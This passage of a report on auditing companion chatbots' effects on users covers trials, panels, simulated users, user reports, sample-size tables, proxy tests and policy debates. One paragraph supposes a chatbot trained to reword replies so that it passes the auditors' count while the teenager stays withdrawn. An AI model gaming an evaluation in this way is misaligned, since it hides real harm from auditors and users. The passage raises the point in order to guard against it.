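| Reports from users and communities | That a harm exists which auditors had overlooked | Reports do not show how common the harm is | Low for the auditor, but takes users' time |
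| Audit of the company's own monitoring | Whether the company looks for effects and acts on them | The audit inherits any flaw in the company's measures | Moderate; needs internal records and staff |

### Trials, panels and company data

Random assignment is the best way to show that a chatbot caused a change. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to treat a model as an intervention and measure its effects on people using behavioural science methods. The length of the trial matters as much as its size. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compared a single session with a month of use. Relationship-seeking models improved users' mood by about 2.5 percentage points compared with relationship-avoiding models. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and users' psychosocial health did not improve. An auditor who measured mood after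 only one session would have reported the benefit but missed its decline.

Panels can run for much longer. Some research projects already let people donate anonymised copies of their chats, so an auditor could pair a year of conversations with regular questionnaires without asking the company for anything. But the auditor has to keep track of people who stop using the product, who may have left because it helped, harmed or bored them. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey for *Living with AI Companions*, 108 no longer used chatbots at all, so a survey of current users would have missed about a quarter of the respondents.

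Company logs cover every user, including people who would never join a study. But to detect a trend, the company has to link a person's conversations over months, which makes the analysis more intrusive as well as more useful.

An auditor who can't do any of this could still check whether the company does. For the teenagers' chatbot, clinicians could write 200 conversations that show a user becoming steadily more dependent, and the auditor could feed them to the company's monitoring system and count how many it flags. The auditor could also take 50 real flags and check what staff did about each one. These tests would be cheap, and they could fit into most existing schemes because they resemble a check on internal controls. They would show whether the company is watching for dependence, but not how many teenagers have become dependent.

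Whichever design they choose, auditors should record what they evaluated, how, with whom, over what period, and how they validated the method. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page card with these five questions and uses it to review 39 systems in which people and AI work together.

### Simulated users

A language model that plays the user costs almost nothing and never drops out, but there is little good evidence that it behaves like a user. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. They were much more likely to rely on confidently worded answers. For college mathematics, they relied on strongly worded answers 90 percent of the time and weakly worded ones 15 percent of the time. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance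 Measurement?*, put the same questions to open-weight models.

One small model always chose to look the answer up, and another almost always relied on a confident answer. In a second test that measured the models' preferences more carefully, the best simulated user misjudged people's rate of reliance by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also misjudged the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given a smaller error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5. The models were fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters. Newer ones may do better, but an auditor would have to show that they do.

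*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an audit that relied on them would be least accurate for those speakers.

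*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It compared simulators with real conversations in mathematics tutoring and document writing, and found that simulators were more realistic when given a profile of the user. But tutoring sessions have a clear goal and end within the hour. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations of long relationships drift into unrealistic scenarios and cannot reveal risks absent from the simulator's training data.

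Simulated users are still the right choice when a test would endanger a real person. Nobody should ask a suicidal 14-year-old to test a chatbot's advice. The auditor should use the simulation only to draw conclusions about what the chatbot does, and should rely on evidence from real teenagers for any conclusions about them.

### Reports from users and communities

People who regularly use a product notice things its testers don't think to look for. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps ordinary users turn such observations into audit reports. It shows them worked examples and topics that others have neglected, lets them compare two sets of outputs side by side, and prompts them to describe what is harmful and to whom. Other users then discuss the reports and check whether they make sense.

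In the main study, 45 students tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and filed 164 reports. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until seeing them next to much better pictures of "Indian people". About three quarters of the reports relied on such comparisons. Ten industry practitioners who evaluate generative AI reviewed the results, and all found the reports helped them understand the harms.

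The study also exposed problems that any such scheme would have to solve. Race and gender made up more than two thirds of the tags for affected groups, and nobody tagged a combination such as disability and education. When 84 paid reviewers checked the reports, on average about 80 percent of them understood why the reporter saw a harm. The research team understood a few reports that most reviewers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people whose group had few members among the reviewers. If so, a majority vote would discard the reports that experts are least likely to write themselves.

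Each report also took about five sets of prompts, most of which produced nothing to report, so paying per report would reward luck. The company still decides what to fix. Several practitioners wanted to prioritize findings that surprised other users, partly because those might attract bad publicity. That makes commercial sense, but it would give low priority to serious harms that users don't find surprising.

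WeAudit worked with images that anyone can inspect. Reports about relationships are harder to check, because a reader of the 15-year-old's conversation doesn't know her mother or her friends. Cha proposes letting users report problems within the conversation. A user could mark a reply that felt wrong, explain why if they wished, and accept, reject or edit other people's descriptions of similar moments. These marks would immediately change how the product treats that user, and disagreement within a community would stay visible. This might serve users better than an annual report does, but an auditor couldn't judge the product from the marks and could use them only as leads for a study with a proper sample.

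### How many people does a study need?

Auditors usually want a study to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, while keeping the chance of a false positive at 5 percent. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on a standard bell curve, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

To detect an average effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 2 × 7.85/*d*² people. To detect a harm that affects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, each group needs about 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)². The last column below assumes two groups and the 39 percent completion rate of the month-long ChatGPT trial.

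| Effect to detect | People per group | People to recruit in total |
|---|---|---|
| Average change of 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 2,000 |
| Average change of 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 8,050 |
| Harm rate rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 11,900 |
| Harm rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 121,000 |
| Harm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 1.2 million |

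A trial with volunteers could not realistically detect the effect in the last row, a doubling of harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 people. Even with 235,000 people in each group, the result would depend on about 24 harmed people in one and 47 in the other. Yet if 900 million people used the product, that doubling would mean 90,000 more people harmed.

Companies can reach these numbers by first releasing a new version to a random share of their users. If a service with ten million users gives the update to 5 percent of them, the smaller group has 500,000 people. The auditor would then have random assignment too, and might need to see only the assignment records and the counts. But the harm has to show up in the logs, and errors by the classifier that looks for it increase the number of users needed. If the classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags 1 user in 1,000, the auditor has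 to distinguish a rate of 11 in 10,000 from one of 12 in 10,000. That takes about 1.8 million people per group, nearly eight times as many as with an error-free classifier.

Some of the worst outcomes, such as a user's hospital admission or death, don't appear in chat logs because the user simply stops typing. To learn about them, auditors need incident data from hospitals, coroners, families and court cases. Twenty such reports could indicate a serious defect or a coincidence, depending on whether the product has ten thousand users or ten million and on how often similar people who don't use it have the same outcomes. Auditors can use incident data to decide what to investigate, but the data rarely prove what effect the chatbot had.

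Trials can therefore detect effects that are fairly common and appear within weeks, such as less satisfaction with friends, less willingness to apologise, or misunderstood medical advice. To study rare crises and delusions, auditors need incident data and logs, preferably from a randomised release. Changes that take years, such as a new view of one's marriage, require panel studies, and the conclusions will be weaker because researchers can't assign people to use a chatbot for ten years.

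### Testing for a behaviour that trials have linked to harm

A company that updates its chatbot every month cannot run a month-long trial for each update. The most practical alternative is the proxy that Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues propose, which is a quick test for a behaviour that experiments have already linked to an effect on users. The following example uses invented numbers to show how an audit of the teenagers' chatbot could work.

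1. The auditor chooses a behaviour and an effect, and writes down how one might lead to the other. Here the behaviour is endorsing a user's decision to avoid other people, and the effect is less time with friends.
2. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to three versions that differ only in this behaviour. The versions endorse withdrawal in 10, 30 and 60 percent of the conversations where it comes up.
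3. After a month, time with friends is about the same in the first two groups but 0.2 standard deviations lower in the third. The auditor sets the limit at 30 percent.
4. The auditor builds a cheap test, with several hundred scripted conversations and a model that counts endorsements. Clinicians check a sample of the counts.
5. Every new version takes this test, in the chat window as well as through the API.
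6. Researchers repeat the trial when the product or its users have changed so much that the old result may no longer hold.

The nearest existing example is *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). A model plays the user in hundreds of five-turn conversations, and three other models check the replies for 13 human-like behaviours. In a separate experiment, 1,101 people talked to either a very human-like chatbot or a barely human-like one, to test whether the counts of these behaviours corresponded to how human the chatbot seemed. Testing another model requires no new participants.

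This is a good template for the fourth and fifth steps, but it validates the counts only against people's perceptions. A chatbot can seem human without making anyone lonely, so auditors would need another trial to use these counts as a proxy for dependence. The researchers also validated the counts only once, on models that companies have long since replaced.

Economides and colleagues give a longer list of candidates for the first step. They divide psychological competence into five areas: whether a system reads the user's situation correctly, responds suitably to emotion, signals an appropriate degree of authority, leaves decisions to the user, and adjusts to the user's age and vulnerability. Each area would still need a trial to link it to an effect on users.

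Even a validated link between a chatbot's replies and their effects on users may not last. If a company knows auditors count endorsements, it may train the chatbot to replace "you don't have to go" with "what would you do with a free evening?" The score would then improve even though the teenager still stays in. Mitchell and colleagues would like developers to use measures of users' wellbeing as training signals, which could do a lot of good, but auditors would then need different measures. Keeping some test conversations secret would also help.

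Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For a finding based on a proxy, the obvious triggers are a new memory feature, a new voice, or a sudden influx of younger users. If a small standing panel's answers get worse while the proxy score stays level, the proxy has probably stopped tracking the effect it stands in for, and the finding should also expire.

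### Should these effects be part of an audit at all?

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should audit effects on users, at least for addiction, emotional dependence and similar harms. They would include a risk if its harmful outcomes can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. Trials make that link easier to establish, since they can connect an effect to a behaviour that the company controls.

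Many people who write audit laws would keep to a narrower list. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have government-licensed organisations check frontier models for catastrophic risk. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal that would also have licensed verifiers assess whether companies keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. There is a reasonable case for this focus, because a model could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people before anyone finishes a survey of users, few organisations are qualified to test for that ability, and people agree that the outcome is bad.

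Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* takes a middle position. Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers, wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for harms to person and property. Companies that volunteer would gain a market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. In May 2026, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets the safety outcomes. But a voluntary scheme would attract companies that expect to pass, and the makers of the most addictive AI companion would have the least reason to apply. Fathom also leaves open whether lawmakers should extend verification to such harms.

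The Center for Democracy & Technology worries more about what a narrow scheme would leave out. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public.

The dispute is partly about who has the skills. An expert in bioweapons may know nothing about adolescent psychology, and an audit that covers everything may cover it all badly. But one firm does not have to do both jobs, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do themselves. The criteria for catastrophic risk are also less clear than they can seem. People agree that mass casualties are terrible, but under the Illinois law each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

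A third option is to leave effects on users to institutions that already deal with injury. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues note that families have sued major developers over harm to vulnerable users of AI companions, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, has opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. A court can examine a person's whole history, including a divorce or bereavement that would not appear in a log. But courts act after the harm is done, and people don't sue over small effects, such as being a fifth of a standard deviation less satisfied with their friends. Clinical researchers have measured this effect, but they usually publish after the company has changed the product, and they can't compel it to hand over data.

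These institutions would all benefit from regular measurements by auditors, and auditors would benefit from the courts' evidence and the researchers' methods. The case for leaving effects on users out of audits is therefore weak, though there is a stronger case for not requiring a pass or fail verdict yet.

### Privacy, paternalism, cost and missing thresholds

Privacy is the most serious practical objection, because the conversations that matter most to an auditor are the ones people least want anyone to read. They also contain secrets about other people, who never agreed to have them read. Companies can have models classify the logs and release only totals, but then no human can check whether the classifications are correct. As a compromise, auditors could ask a few thousand volunteers to let researchers read their chats, and test the models on those before using them on everyone else's.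 Volunteers may write more guardedly than other users, so the measured error rates would be approximate.

The objection that these audits are paternalistic is harder to answer with a better method. An adult may know that a companion chatbot takes up her evenings and still prefer it to the alternatives, and an auditor who scores her attachment as harm is overriding her judgement. Auditors could instead ask participants at the start what they want from the chatbot and how much time they hope to spend on it, then report how often it leads them away from those aims. This respects people's choices but works badly when the chatbot changes their aims. The objection is much weaker for 14-year-olds, since parents and legislators already restrict what companies may sell them.

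Trials also raise an ethical problem, because researchers who suspect that a behaviour is harmful have to expose people to it. Auditors can often avoid this by comparing the current product with a version that shows less of the behaviour, so that nobody gets anything worse than the company already offers.

The cost depends on how often the work has to be repeated. Paying each of the 8,050 recruits needed to find an effect of 0.1 standard deviations $50 would cost about $400,000, similar to Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. A company with revenues above $500 million can afford that once a year, but a small developer can't. Since a trial of a behaviour can inform audits of many products that share it, a regulator or an industry fund could pay for the trial once and let everyone use the cheap test. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues say that most research platforms support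 only single sessions, so someone would also have to build a way to follow people securely for months.

Auditors have no thresholds for acceptable effects, but they can report an effect without judging it, as New York's auditors do with impact ratios. The record there suggests, however, that companies with bad numbers may keep them private. A firmer rule would require that a new version be no worse than the last one by more than a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.1 standard deviations and the two versions are equal, a trial with 1,570 people per group has an 80 percent chance of showing that the new version meets the rule. But ten successive updates could each satisfy the rule while making users 0.09 standard deviations lonelier, which would add up to 0.9, a very large change. Auditors therefore have to compare each new version with a fixed early version or with people who do not use the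 chatbot.
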